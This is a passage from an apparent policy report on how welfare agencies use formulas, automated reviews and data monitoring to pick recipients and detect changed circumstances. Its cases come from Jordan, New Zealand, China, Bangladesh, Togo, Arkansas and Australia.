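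Recalculating the weights fixes the smaller problem, and the new sample survey it requires costs about $1.3 million in the median country. Visiting every registered household again fixes the larger problem but costs about $31 million. The study still recommends that most programmes do both every one to three years, because sending benefits to the wrong households is also expensive.

A new visit would record that the family in the example had sold its television, but a visit made before the sale would produce the same score as one made before the illness. Frequent updates can keep errors near the starting level of 37.1%, but that level already includes errors for families whose traits make them look better off than they are.

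Neighbours' rankings also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso in which a formula was more accurate at first, but the community's ranking was more accurate after just one year, partly because residents gave more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

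Jordan launched a cash transfer programme called Takaful in May 2019 with help from World Bank loans. The National Aid Fund, the agency that runs it, first checks whether a household is eligible, including whether it is below the official poverty line. It then ranks eligible households with a formula of 57 indicators and pays the poorest. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

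The fund takes most of its data from the records of 37 government agencies and the rest from an application form. Large families, households headed by women and those with a chronically ill member are more likely to qualify. Owning an older car or using more electricity and water makes a household less likely to qualify. A household that owns a car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231), cannot qualify.

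The formula can account for some illnesses, but it may still count a possession as wealth when the family cannot afford to use it. Mariam, who lives in a poor southern village, lost her payments in 2022. She blamed the car that her family used to fetch water, though they sometimes had no money for diesel.

#### Debts and the limit on expenses

Applicants report their living expenses, including loan repayments, on the form, but it limits how far these can exceed income. Applicants and the shop workers who help them apply said the website rejected expenses above income. The fund said it allowed a difference of about 20%.

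Abdelhameed, a coffee shop worker with two children, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of about 460. As the fund describes the rule, he could have declared expenses of about 300. He instead declared expenses equal to his income, so his application did not show his monthly shortfall of about 210 dinars. His siblings abroad helped him cover the shortfall in some months.

Other applicants declared a higher income instead. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Ibrahim had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant but declared an income of 300 dinars to avoid the error message. This could have hurt his chances, because the fund ranks applicants by declared income whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate. The formula estimates income partly from documented expenses, such as electricity bills, so a household that pays its bills with borrowed money could look better off than it is.

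The fund said it introduced the limit after an audit found many applicants who declared high expenses and no income. Some may have been lying to get more support, but an honest family that had just lost its earner and was living on credit would give the same figures. An official could ask to see the shopkeeper's account book, whereas the website makes the applicant change the figures.

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful, so its report cannot give an error rate. Many applicants could only guess why the fund had refused them, because it does not publish the full list of indicators or their weights. The evidence about expenses is stronger because the fund confirmed there was a limit.

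In its reply, the fund also said that only the rules on new cars and larger businesses excluded anyone by themselves, and that about 25% of recipients owned cars. The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan. The bank added that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people.

#### Home visits and appeals

Staff visit applicants or call them by video to check their details. If staff correct the data, the formula ranks the household again. This works well for facts the formula uses, such as whether a family lives in a tent or an apartment. It is less clear what staff can do about an unpaid shop bill, though the fund said it would consider extra support if a visit revealed more severe poverty. One couple said an interviewer on a video call asked them to show "something messy" as proof of need.

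The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had 107 employees for the whole programme, so even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle 934. Its call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or about 2,300 each. The fund said it responded to 98% of complaints, but a response can simply repeat the refusal, as happened to one woman who appealed and was given no explanation.

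#### Changes since 2023

The Jordanian news site Khaberni reported in *250,000 Jordanian families receive monthly aid from the National Aid Fund* (2026) that about 250,000 families now receive monthly aid from the fund's programmes. Payments still range from 40 to 136 dinars. In September 2026 the fund's director said its budget could meet all the applications it received, Saraya News reported in *From 40 to 136 dinars*. If so, who receives aid should depend much less on the ranking than it did in 2022, and more on the eligibility checks.

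Khaberni reported that each month the fund also stops paying 1,500 to 1,700 families. Some no longer need the money. Ammon News' *2,778 families exit National Aid support after members secure jobs, Ministry says* (2026) describes families who left after members found work through a national employment programme. These totals do not show how many others were still poor when their payments stopped, or whether the fund still limits the expenses applicants can declare.

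### Cost and favouritism

Supporters of formulas argue that they are cheap and hard to manipulate. A formula treats households with the same recorded traits alike, and a village leader cannot move a cousin up the list. Agencies also need some way to choose recipients when they can neither verify incomes nor pay everyone.

Whether a poverty formula saves money depends on the alternative. In Indonesia, the formula cost $146 per neighbourhood to administer, more than twice the $65 for a public ranking, although the gap was smaller once the researchers counted residents' time. Both amounts are small compared with a year of benefits. But a formula becomes less accurate every year, and the main expense is the repeated household visits that keep it current.

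A more radical alternative is to pay everyone the same amount. Gazeaud's *A very poor means test?* cites a 2018 study of nine African countries, which found that formulas reduced poverty only slightly more on average than equal payments. Equal payments would also reach a family after a sudden loss without anyone detecting it, though each payment would be smaller under a fixed budget.

The evidence on favouritism is mixed. Alatas and colleagues restricted half of the ranking meetings to local leaders, and the error rate was no higher than in the others. When neighbours did the ranking, leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive the payment than under the formula. But the payment was only $3, made once, and a monthly benefit would give leaders more reason to cheat. The researchers also acknowledged that people might learn to manipulate the process over time.

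People may also suspect favouritism even when a formula prevents it. Fourteen of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed in Jordan doubted that the selection was fair, and nine of them suspected nepotism or corruption. The organisation could not verify these suspicions, and applicants could not rule them out because the formula's weights were secret.

The best argument for a formula is that it was slightly more accurate than the neighbours at separating households near the poverty line. That supports using it for a first selection, but not for the final decision. In the mixed method used in Indonesia, the formula made the final decision, so it could reject a sick man's family after the neighbours had put them forward. The mixed method cost the most, was no more accurate than the neighbours alone, and produced more complaints than their ranking did.

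Alatas and colleagues suggested reversing the order, so that the formula would draw up the list and residents could then add some very poor households it had missed. They did not test this. This approach would require money for the extra places and a check on who fills them, but a family living on a shopkeeper's credit could get onto the list while it still owned a television.

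## Three ways to find changed circumstances: yearly reviews, continuous monitoring and disaster payments

Even an up-to-date poverty score can miss a family whose earner has just fallen ill, so an agency needs another way to notice sudden changes. It can question every household once a year, watch other agencies' records for signs of trouble, or pay people in a place where a disaster is about to strike. The table compares an example of each.

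| | Yearly review (New Zealand) | Continuous monitoring (China) | Disaster payment (Bangladesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a check | The calendar | A record such as a large medical bill, a local official's visit, or the household's own request | A flood forecast |
| Who confirms the change | Software, if the household reports no change online; otherwise staff | Local officials, who visit the household | Nobody checks each household's loss |
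| How long it takes | Up to 52 weeks, unless the household reports the change sooner | The time the record takes to arrive, plus the visit and approvals | Days, with payment before the flood peaks |
| Whom it misses | People whose lives change just after a review, and people who cannot answer the form | Households whose trouble leaves no record and who do not ask for help | People outside the forecast area, off the list or without a mobile money account |

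### New Zealand's yearly check

New Zealand had good reason to check its records, since a sample survey suggested that the Ministry of Social Development was paying almost half of beneficiaries the wrong amount, according to RNZ's *Sample reveals half of beneficiaries paid wrongly by MSD* (2023). The survey did not separate overpayments from underpayments.

A law passed in June 2025 requires the ministry to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualify and receive the right amount. Parliament passed it in just over five weeks, and it came into force on 2 March 2026 (News Wire, *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut*, 2026). The law covers help with housing and disability costs, the main benefit for people whose health severely limits their work, and some state pensions. The ministry expects to check about 330,000 people a year.

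*Confirming your circumstances*, a guide from Work and Income, the ministry's frontline service, explains the process. The ministry sends each person a form, partly filled in with what it already knows about their family, work, income and housing. If the person returns it online and reports no change, software completes the review. Staff handle all paper forms and any online form that reports a change. If the person does not respond by the due date, their payments stop automatically.

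Suppose a woman who gets help with her rent completes a review due on 10 March 2026, and her rent goes up the next day. Her next review is due on 9 March 2027. She is supposed to report the increase herself, but if she does not, the ministry will not ask about it until the next form arrives, about 11 months later. If changes are spread evenly over the year, an average of six months will pass between an unreported change and the next due date.

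People in a crisis may also find the form hard to answer. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement*, written in February 2025, proposed exceptions to such reviews for people who spend more than 13 weeks in hospital, live in residential care, or cannot leave an area under a state of emergency. Others could ask for up to 20 more working days, or for an exemption if extra time would not help. Someone in hospital for ten weeks would therefore have to ask the ministry for more time or an exemption. Work and Income tells people to make contact before the due date, which a patient too ill to open the letter is unlikely to do.

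### Payments stopped while the forms waited

The Ministry of Social Development expected about a third of the people who responded to report a change, but around 80% did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Staff therefore had more than twice as many changes to assess as expected from the same number of replies.

Paper forms added to the work. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) reports that only about 46% of forms came back online. Staff would therefore have had to handle more than half of the forms even if nobody had reported a change. A fault also stopped some of the emails that tell people they have new correspondence.

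The software kept stopping payments on the due date without anyone's involvement, but a person had to process each form that reported a change. Once staff fell behind, people who had returned the form on time lost money as if they had ignored it. The ministry could have prevented this with a rule that a returned form delays the suspension until someone reads it. Some people would then have received too much for a few more weeks, but nobody would have lost a payment because of the backlog.

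A separate mistake in the law stopped the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, for some people on the state pension or the veteran's pension.

| Who lost payments | Cause | People | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on a main benefit | Backlog | 2,460 | NZ$390 on average; about NZ$850,000 in total |
| People on supplementary help, such as housing support | Backlog | 11,990 | NZ$140 on average; about NZ$1.7 million in total |
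| Pensioners and veterans who lost the winter payment | Gap in the law | 16,270 | NZ$301.06 at most, by the ministry's account |

Some people had their payments restored before the next payday and lost nothing. Others waited much longer, and one person on a main benefit was owed almost NZ$3,000.

The backlog affected 14,450 people, or about one for every ten reviews the ministry had done by September. To find them, staff had to check 51,000 files one at a time because the ministry kept no central count of people whose benefits it had suspended even though they had replied. In August the social development minister, Louise Upston, answered "No" when an MP asked whether the process had wrongfully cut any main benefits. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon gave Parliament a similar assurance. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that he later apologised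 for the suspensions but maintained that his answer had been correct at the time.

The ministry blames the errors on its workload forecast, while its staff's union blames job cuts. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) says the ministry has lost more than 700 roles, almost 10% of its workforce, and that the errors would not have happened without the cuts. More staff would have helped, but there were 2.4 times as many changes as the ministry had planned for, which would have strained a full workforce too.

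The ministry expects the reviews to take less time in later years because its records will be more current. That is plausible, since the first round picked up changes that had built up over a long time. The large number of changes is also the best evidence for the yearly check, although it does not show how many people were due more money and how many less.

### The staff member who asked about the winter payment

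The 2025 law did not include a clause to protect pensioners' winter heating payments, so a pensioner who did not return the review form for another entitlement could lose the heating payment too. The ministry says it never intended this.

A staff member questioned the suspensions on 30 April 2026, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. Frontline staff and clients kept raising the problem in between, some of them through their local MPs' offices, according to News Wire's report on the ministry's review. Each time, they were told that the system was working as the law required. The review called this "technically correct" but said the queries should have prompted the ministry to ask whether the law matched the policy.

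The software in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework left out a discretion that Parliament had created, while New Zealand's software followed a law that did not reflect what the government wanted. An override button would not have solved the New Zealand problem if the law gave caseworkers no grounds to use it. They needed a way to have the rule reconsidered. They noticed the problem in two days, but the ministry took three and a half months to act.

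The winter payment also shows why the Ministry of Social Development uses automation. Most recipients qualify simply because they receive another benefit, and software grants the payment without an application. More than 900,000 people were receiving it in June 2022. The ministry estimated that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That works out at 37 or 38 grants per person per day.

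The ministry has paid all the arrears, but says the law does not allow it to pay compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit. A pensioner who borrowed money for a power bill would receive the missing payments but not the interest on the loan.

### Turning a choice into a duty

Before either of the new laws, the ministry was already using software to send out yearly review forms, then suspend and cancel the payments of people who did not complete them. But the law at the time treated these steps as discretionary, meaning an official had to choose whether to take them.

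The impact statement recommended making the reviews mandatory. If the ministry "must" review a benefit every 52 weeks, nobody has to decide whether a review is appropriate, and a computer can start it. New Zealand changed its law to fit a process it had already automated, whereas Australia had gone from "must" to "may" without updating its software. New Zealand's change makes the process more legally secure, but it also removes a point at which an official could have decided against a review.

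A second law, the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act, went much further. Parliament passed it under urgency, which shortens debate, and it became law on 4 June 2026, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the Act lets the ministry approve software to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified parts of the law. The ministry says it will not use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, for these decisions.

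The law also adds two benefits to the yearly check, both for people who care for children whose parents cannot look after them. Software has been able to continue or suspend these benefits since 1 July 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026).

One part of the law sends more cases to staff for review. If someone has reported no change in their income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, staff must consider whether they need more information before the benefit continues. The same applies to people who receive only supplementary help and declare no income. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) presents this as a way to keep payments accurate. It is a sensible use of staff time, because someone who reports no changes may have a stable life or may have stopped reading the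 forms. But someone whose circumstances changed early in the three years could be underpaid for years before staff check.

### Medical certificates and eighteenth birthdays

People who receive a benefit because of illness or disability often need a new medical certificate when the old one expires. Under the 2026 law, the ministry asks for the new certificate at least 20 working days before the old one expires, where practicable, and software suspends the benefit if the person does not respond in time. For certain benefits, software can process a new certificate that reports no changes.

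Suppose a man's medical certificate expires on a Friday and his doctor cancels that week's appointment. According to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, he can get up to 40 more working days, about eight weeks, if he contacts the ministry before the certificate expires. The guide lists bereavement and appointments rescheduled by a health provider as good reasons for an extension. If he assumes the clinic will sort it out and doesn't call, he could lose his income even though he is still as ill.

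The ministry rejected having staff handle certificates because of the cost. It processed more than 400,000 certificates for one benefit in a year, which would occupy about 40 full-time staff if each took ten minutes. That is a real expense, but far smaller than the cost of the 600 people needed to grant winter payments by hand. The ministry could reduce the number of staff further by automating renewals and having a person check only the suspensions.

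CCS Disability Action, a disability support organisation, objects that health conditions fluctuate and do not fit fixed rules. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (CCS Disability Action, 2026) describes a man who spent about 12 months trying to stop the ministry from sending automated notices about work to his wife, who has young-onset dementia. Staff knew she would not recover, but they agreed that the notices were automated and hard to interrupt, and seemingly had no simple way to stop them.

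The organisation also argues that people with permanent conditions should not have to keep proving that they qualify. The ministry already exempts about a third of people on the main disability benefit from further medical assessments. But they still have to complete the yearly form about their income and housing, and the new law lets the ministry send people for an examination if it has a question about their eligibility.

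The law also changes what happens if a parent does not answer. Previously, a child who turned 18 stayed on the parent's benefit until the end of the year. Now software removes the child at 18 unless the parent confirms that the child is still studying and financially dependent. If a pupil turns 18 on 10 May and the parent misses the letter, the family could lose more than seven months of support. The new rule reduces overpayments to families whose children have left school, but it underpays families who qualify and do not reply.

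The ministry expects this change to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years. It expects the wider package, which includes the 2025 law, to save NZ$157.9 million, according to its paper *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes*. CCS Disability Action argues that a system designed to save money will push towards refusals. Some savings should come from ending overpayments, which is a legitimate aim. But the impact statement also counted savings from more suspensions and cancellations, some of which affect people who qualify but miss a deadline.

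### New Zealand's standard for automated decisions

The Ministry of Social Development's automated systems must meet an internal standard, which the ministry revised in 2026. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires staff to assess a system's accuracy before using it and to make sure, as far as possible, that it will not deny people their correct entitlement. If staff cannot reduce bias enough, they must include "substantial human involvement", so the decision no longer counts as automated.

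The revision strengthened the rights of people who challenge a decision. The earlier version required only that the review not be automated. The new one requires that human reviewers have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the details the software considered. A reviewer could therefore take account of a cancelled doctor's appointment even if the form had no box for it. But the person has to challenge the decision first, and the standard does not require anyone to review the decision before a payment stops.

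The standard is weaker on discretion. Work and Income says the ministry will automate decisions that follow clear rules and need no judgment. But the standard allows the ministry to automate discretionary decisions if staff have identified the legal risks and the responsible manager has reduced, removed or accepted them, so the manager could accept a risk that falls mainly on claimants.

CCS Disability Action points out that the ministry can rewrite the standard without going back to Parliament. The ministry can change the wording this way, but the 2026 law sets out what the standard must take into account and widens the list of bodies the ministry must consult on it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner supported these safeguards but remained concerned about how broad the power to automate is.

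Experts disagree about how far automation should go. In RNZ's *AI use for job seekers* (2025), computer scientist Edmund Lai saw no problem with software renewing routine benefits while people examined the rest, but he opposed using it to cut benefits. Simon McCallum, another AI expert, worried that staff who received only the cases the computer had not approved would start to see those people as a problem. Both concerns apply to the yearly check, because software approves the easy cases, suspends benefits for people who do not answer, and leaves everyone else to staff.

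### China's monitoring of households at risk

China's authorities look for changed circumstances without waiting for a yearly form. In 2020 the government began monitoring rural households that might fall into poverty, including some that had recently escaped it. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees social assistance, also runs a national database of people on low incomes. By late 2023 the database covered about 66 million people, nearly 5% of the population.

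In October 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, circulated the ministry's plan for expanding the system, *Opinions on Strengthening Dynamic Monitoring of Low-Income Populations*. It asks departments to share data that could reveal a household in trouble, such as records of serious illness, disability, job loss, disasters or accidents. An alert goes to local officials, who are supposed to visit the household and find out what help it needs. Officials say the approach combines "big data" with "iron feet", meaning visits on foot.

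The rural system can find a household when its members apply for help, when local officials notice a problem on their rounds, or when a government department finds a warning sign in its records. The household then authorises officials to check its finances, the village discusses the case and posts the result publicly, and the county makes the final decision. This gives people a chance to ask about a loan or an illness, but each step adds to the delay.

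Suppose a farmer has a hospital bill of 80,000 yuan, and his health insurance pays 50,000. He borrows the other 30,000 from his brother. South Africa's monthly bank check could count the loan as income. In China, the health insurance record could prompt an official to visit him, and under the rules a large medical bill counts as a cause of hardship even if his income has not changed. An official who sees the bill can also understand why he borrowed the money.

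If the same farmer decides he cannot afford treatment, there is no bill to trigger an alert. The system is therefore least likely to detect illness in families too poor to see a doctor, unless they apply for help or a village official knows about the illness.

#### Accuracy and pressure on officials

The system's accuracy is hard to judge because the number of people in the database does not show how many families the alerts missed or how many visits were unnecessary. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers in China*, Golan, Sicular and Umapathi (2017) used surveys from 2007 to 2009 to study the country's main rural assistance programme, and found that it missed many poor households and paid many that were not poor. The surveys were done long before the current database existed, so the findings show why the government wanted better information but not whether the new system provides it.

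Officials' incentives could distort the results in either direction. China's leaders have told local governments to prevent any large-scale return to poverty. Officials may add doubtful cases to the list because they fear blame for missing a family, or leave real cases off because they fear that a growing list will look like failure. Extra checks also take time, and the central government has campaigned against excessive paperwork for local officials.

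#### Privacy

A household gives up a great deal of information to get this help. Officials can check its property, vehicles and bank deposits, and neighbours learn from the public notice who has asked for support. The checks identify families in need, but they can also lead officials to end assistance to a family whose finances have improved.

A visit to check on someone's welfare can also be surveillance, especially if the person needs the benefit too much to refuse. *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), by the political scientist Jennifer Pan, shows this, though in an older urban programme. City officials gave assistance to some people, such as former prisoners, because the state saw them as a threat to public order, and regular contact over the benefit helped officials keep watch on them.

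### Flood payments in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, paid households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before a severe flood reached its peak. It had agreed in advance what level of forecast would release the money. A forecast about ten days ahead started the preparations, and a second about five days ahead triggered the payments. The agency sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each by mobile money, without requiring proof that the flood had damaged their homes.

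*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms.

The researchers did not assign the payments at random, so some of the difference could reflect earlier differences between the two groups. But the result makes sense, because a family with cash before a flood can buy food or move its animals, while a family paid months later may already have sold them. The study also found that receiving the money even a day earlier made a difference.

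The method gains speed by allowing some errors. A household on the list would have received the money even if its house stayed dry. If the flood had never arrived, the programme would have spent about $1.2 million on a false alarm, though the money would still have gone to vulnerable families. Exclusion errors are more serious, because a poor family could receive nothing if it was not on the list, had no mobile money account or lived just outside the forecast area.

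Forecasts work for floods because a flood affects many neighbours at once, but they cannot identify the one family in a village whose father has lost his job.

### Phone data in Togo

In 2020, the pandemic reduced incomes across Togo, and the government had no complete register of poor households. Its emergency programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations recorded in the voter register. When the programme later expanded to rural areas, the government, researchers and the charity GiveDirectly used phone data to choose recipients.

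The team first used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). It then interviewed several thousand phone users and trained a machine-learning model to link poverty to patterns in their phone use, such as how often they made calls or used mobile data. The model estimated which other subscribers in those cantons lived on less than $1.25 a day. Those people could register by phone and receive mobile money without meeting an official.

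Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* that the method reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the location-based methods the government had considered. These reductions are relative, so if a location-based method missed 60 out of 100 poor people, the phone method would miss 47 to 58. They also estimated that phone data would produce 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods based on a complete register of households, which Togo did not have.

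People without a phone, a SIM card or a voter card could not register on their own, however poor they were. Family members may also share one phone, so its records do not always describe the applicant.

Another important limit was that the model estimated who was poor in general, not who had just lost their income. It is difficult to measure all of a household's spending in a phone interview, so for the rural programme the researchers trained the model to predict a poverty score, which has the same limit. The model helped deliver money quickly in a crisis, but it did not detect how the crisis had affected each family.

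*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), a later paper by members of the same team, tested whether phone data could pick up short-term changes by comparing people randomly chosen to receive Novissi payments with people who were not. Surveys showed that the money improved food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone records did not show a similar benefit. If phone data cannot detect an improvement from several months of cash payments, it may also miss the harm from several months without wages.

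### Faster detection and wider surveillance

More data can shorten the delay, but how much an agency needs depends on the event. For a flood, it needs a forecast and a list of people to pay. For an illness or a lost job, it needs either personal records or a person who asks. Collecting more data does not always help. Togo's method required call records, which can reveal much more than poverty, yet it could not show which families had suffered a sudden loss.

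An advantage of New Zealand's yearly form is that it asks people to correct the information the government holds, so they can see much of it and explain what has changed. An agency that quietly monitors bank accounts or phone records may learn of a change sooner, but the household may not find out what the agency has seen until a payment stops.

The purpose of an alert matters as much as its speed. A hospital bill could prompt an offer of help, but the same data exchange could reveal a relative's loan and lead to a cut. Agencies could limit the harm by letting software start a payment or request a visit, but requiring a person to contact the household before reducing or stopping its support. This would cost money, because some people would keep benefits they no longer qualified for while they waited for the call. Under this rule, someone in New Zealand would have opened the 14,450 people's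 forms before their payments stopped.

Agencies could collect less data by asking for permission when a household needs help. A woman who has just lost her job could allow a single check of her wages instead of permanent access to her bank account. This would protect her privacy and show the official why her income fell, but it would work only if she knew she could ask.

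## Home care in Arkansas and Australia: assessors who may not change the result

A nurse who visits a sick man at home can see that he cannot lift a cup, which no bank check or poverty score would show. Arkansas, and later Australia, kept these visits but let a formula decide how much care a person gets. The assessor asks the questions and records the answers, but may not change the result.

### Arkansas: a formula for weekly hours of care

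Arkansas's Medicaid programme, part of the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for helpers who bathe, feed and lift disabled people at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to set the weekly hours of help. From January 2016, a formula used the nurse's answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

Many people lost hours of care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Lawsuits over the cuts revealed that the software company had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes, and that a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. A nurse could see that a patient needed more help, but she could not see the coding mistake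 or correct its effect.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula, and a trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018. The recipients won because the state had not given the public proper notice that it was replacing nurses' judgement. The courts did not rule out using a formula to set hours of care, so a state that gave proper notice could try the same design again.

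### How an Australian assessment becomes a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. Assessors must use a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) and the department's internal papers describe the process:

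1. An assessor meets the older person, preferably face to face, and works through 12 sections on health, memory, mood, social life and safety at home. Some questions appear only if an earlier answer calls for them.
2. The assessor uses one or more of 11 standard clinical measures where they apply.
3. The assessor selects "Finalise IAT", and an algorithm produces a funding level. Until then, the assessor cannot recommend any funded service.
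4. The assessor writes a support plan with the older person.
5. An official called an assessment delegate approves the services and the level.

The clinical measures include tests for dementia, questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and scales for incontinence. Older Aboriginal people can take versions of the dementia test designed for them. If the assessor is not a clinician, a clinician has to join for the clinical questions, ideally by video call during the visit.

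The mobility measure rates what a person can do rather than what they usually do. A man who manages to stand up for the assessor, but rarely tries when alone because he is afraid of falling, could score as more mobile than his daily life suggests. A good assessor would notice his fear and could record it, but could not raise his level because of it.

According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the algorithm starts with how well the person can function, then accounts for how far other people already meet their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

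Suppose two women cannot shower alone. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, and the other has nobody. The second woman has a greater unmet need and may get a higher level. If the daughter then has a stroke and can no longer help, the first woman's level stays the same until someone assesses her again, because her recorded answers still include her daughter's help.

The annual budgets for the eight levels differ widely. The figures below, in Australian dollars, come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) and have applied since 1 July 2026. The last column shows 60% of each budget, the amount some people receive at first.

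| Level | Full annual budget | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | $6,606 |
| 2 | $16,451 | $9,871 |
| 3 | $22,537 | $13,522 |
| 4 | $30,469 | $18,281 |
| 5 | $40,730 | $24,438 |
| 6 | $49,365 | $29,619 |
| 7 | $59,660 | $35,796 |
| 8 | $80,137 | $48,082 |

A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, which affects how soon their funding arrives. People in the urgent category always get their full budget when the department allocates funding. Others may get 60% of their budget as interim funding until the rest is available, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). Someone at level 7 with 60% funding has less to spend than someone at level 5 with full funding. Until the full budget arrives, a wrong priority category can therefore cost a person more than being placed one level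 too low.

### How assessors lost the override

The department gathered data for the algorithm in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry's review, which is among the department's released papers, did not assess whether the system would work well enough to replace the person with final responsibility for funding decisions. That was the most important question, but it was outside the review's scope. The consultants examined the data but not the model built from it. They mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024-25, and they thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it affect funding. They understood that further testing would help settle how far a person would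 keep final responsibility.

The consultants also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale for older people in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most 660 assessments each. The consultants thought this was probably because few participants had met the criteria for those tests. Dementia tests were also rare in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. A formula built on the trial was therefore based on fewer cases showing how these conditions affect the need for care.

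In May 2025, a guide for assessors still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's result, as the aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reported. The department changed this on 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme and the new Aged Care Act came into force. It told assessors that they could override the result only to recommend:

- short-term support, such as care to help someone recover, care at the end of life, or care after a hospital stay
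- a place in residential care, if they were not also recommending ongoing home support

An assessor could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department called this a clarification and said it was based on clear legal guidance. The Act requires officials to set levels by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules, and the department concluded that those rules allowed only the computed level. That reading may well be correct, but it was still a change for assessors who had read the May guide.

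Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who now receives home care, served on the working group that helped design the tool. She told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments, and called the finished system a betrayal of that intention.

The override function stayed in the software, which asks assessors for a reason when they use it. The department said it would monitor each organisation's overrides and raise any that broke the guidance as part of managing its contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but the organisations had a financial reason to be careful. According to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national auditor (ANAO), the department had awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion.

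Here the software had an override step, but the rules did not allow assessors to use it for ongoing home care. The Targeted Compliance Framework had the opposite fault, because its software had no step for a choice that the law allowed. Since the Act leaves the method to the rules, the government might be able to restore the override by amending the rules, without waiting for Parliament.

### When an illness gets worse quickly

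Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control muscles. People gradually lose the ability to walk, use their hands, speak and swallow, and many die within two or three years of diagnosis. Their needs can change completely between one assessment and the next.

Suppose a woman with the disease has an assessment in March, when she can walk with a frame and dress with some help. The algorithm puts her at level 4. By June she cannot stand or hold a spoon, and a new assessment would put her at level 8. The level 8 budget is A$49,669 a year higher, or about A$4,140 a month. If it takes three months to get the higher budget, she misses about A$12,400 of care when she may need help day and night.

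To get a new level, she or someone supporting her has to ask for a support plan review. An assessment organisation decides how urgent it is and whether she needs a full reassessment. If she does, an assessor completes the tool again, the algorithms produce a new result, a delegate approves it, and she may then have to wait for the money. An override would not remove any of these steps, but it could have let an assessor who knew the disease set a level at the March visit that allowed for the next few months. This would have tied up money before she needed it, so it might have been cheaper to use the March visit to schedule a second assessment for June.

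She can get some help sooner. Under the department's manual, people with an urgent need and a fully allocated budget can receive services from a separate, more basic home support programme before their reassessment. If there is an immediate risk to health or safety, the My Aged Care contact centre can arrange nursing, personal care, meals and transport, and an assessor must then make contact within two weeks. She may also have saved part of her earlier budgets, but at level 4 she can carry over at most A$1,000 from one quarter to the next, less than two weeks of her normal budget.

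The End-of-Life Pathway provides about A$25,000 for up to 16 weeks, which is about the same weekly amount as level 8. Assessors can override the algorithm to recommend it, but only for people with three months or less to live. They therefore cannot set aside the computed result for a dying patient who has a year left, even if she already needs almost as much care as someone in her last three months.

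MND Australia, the national organisation for people with motor neurone disease, said in April 2026 that the system was causing them real harm. Its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for an investigation of the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. Senator Paul Scarr told Parliament about a person with the disease who had sought more support and been assessed with the tool, and he objected in *Senate Speech* that assessors could not override the result.

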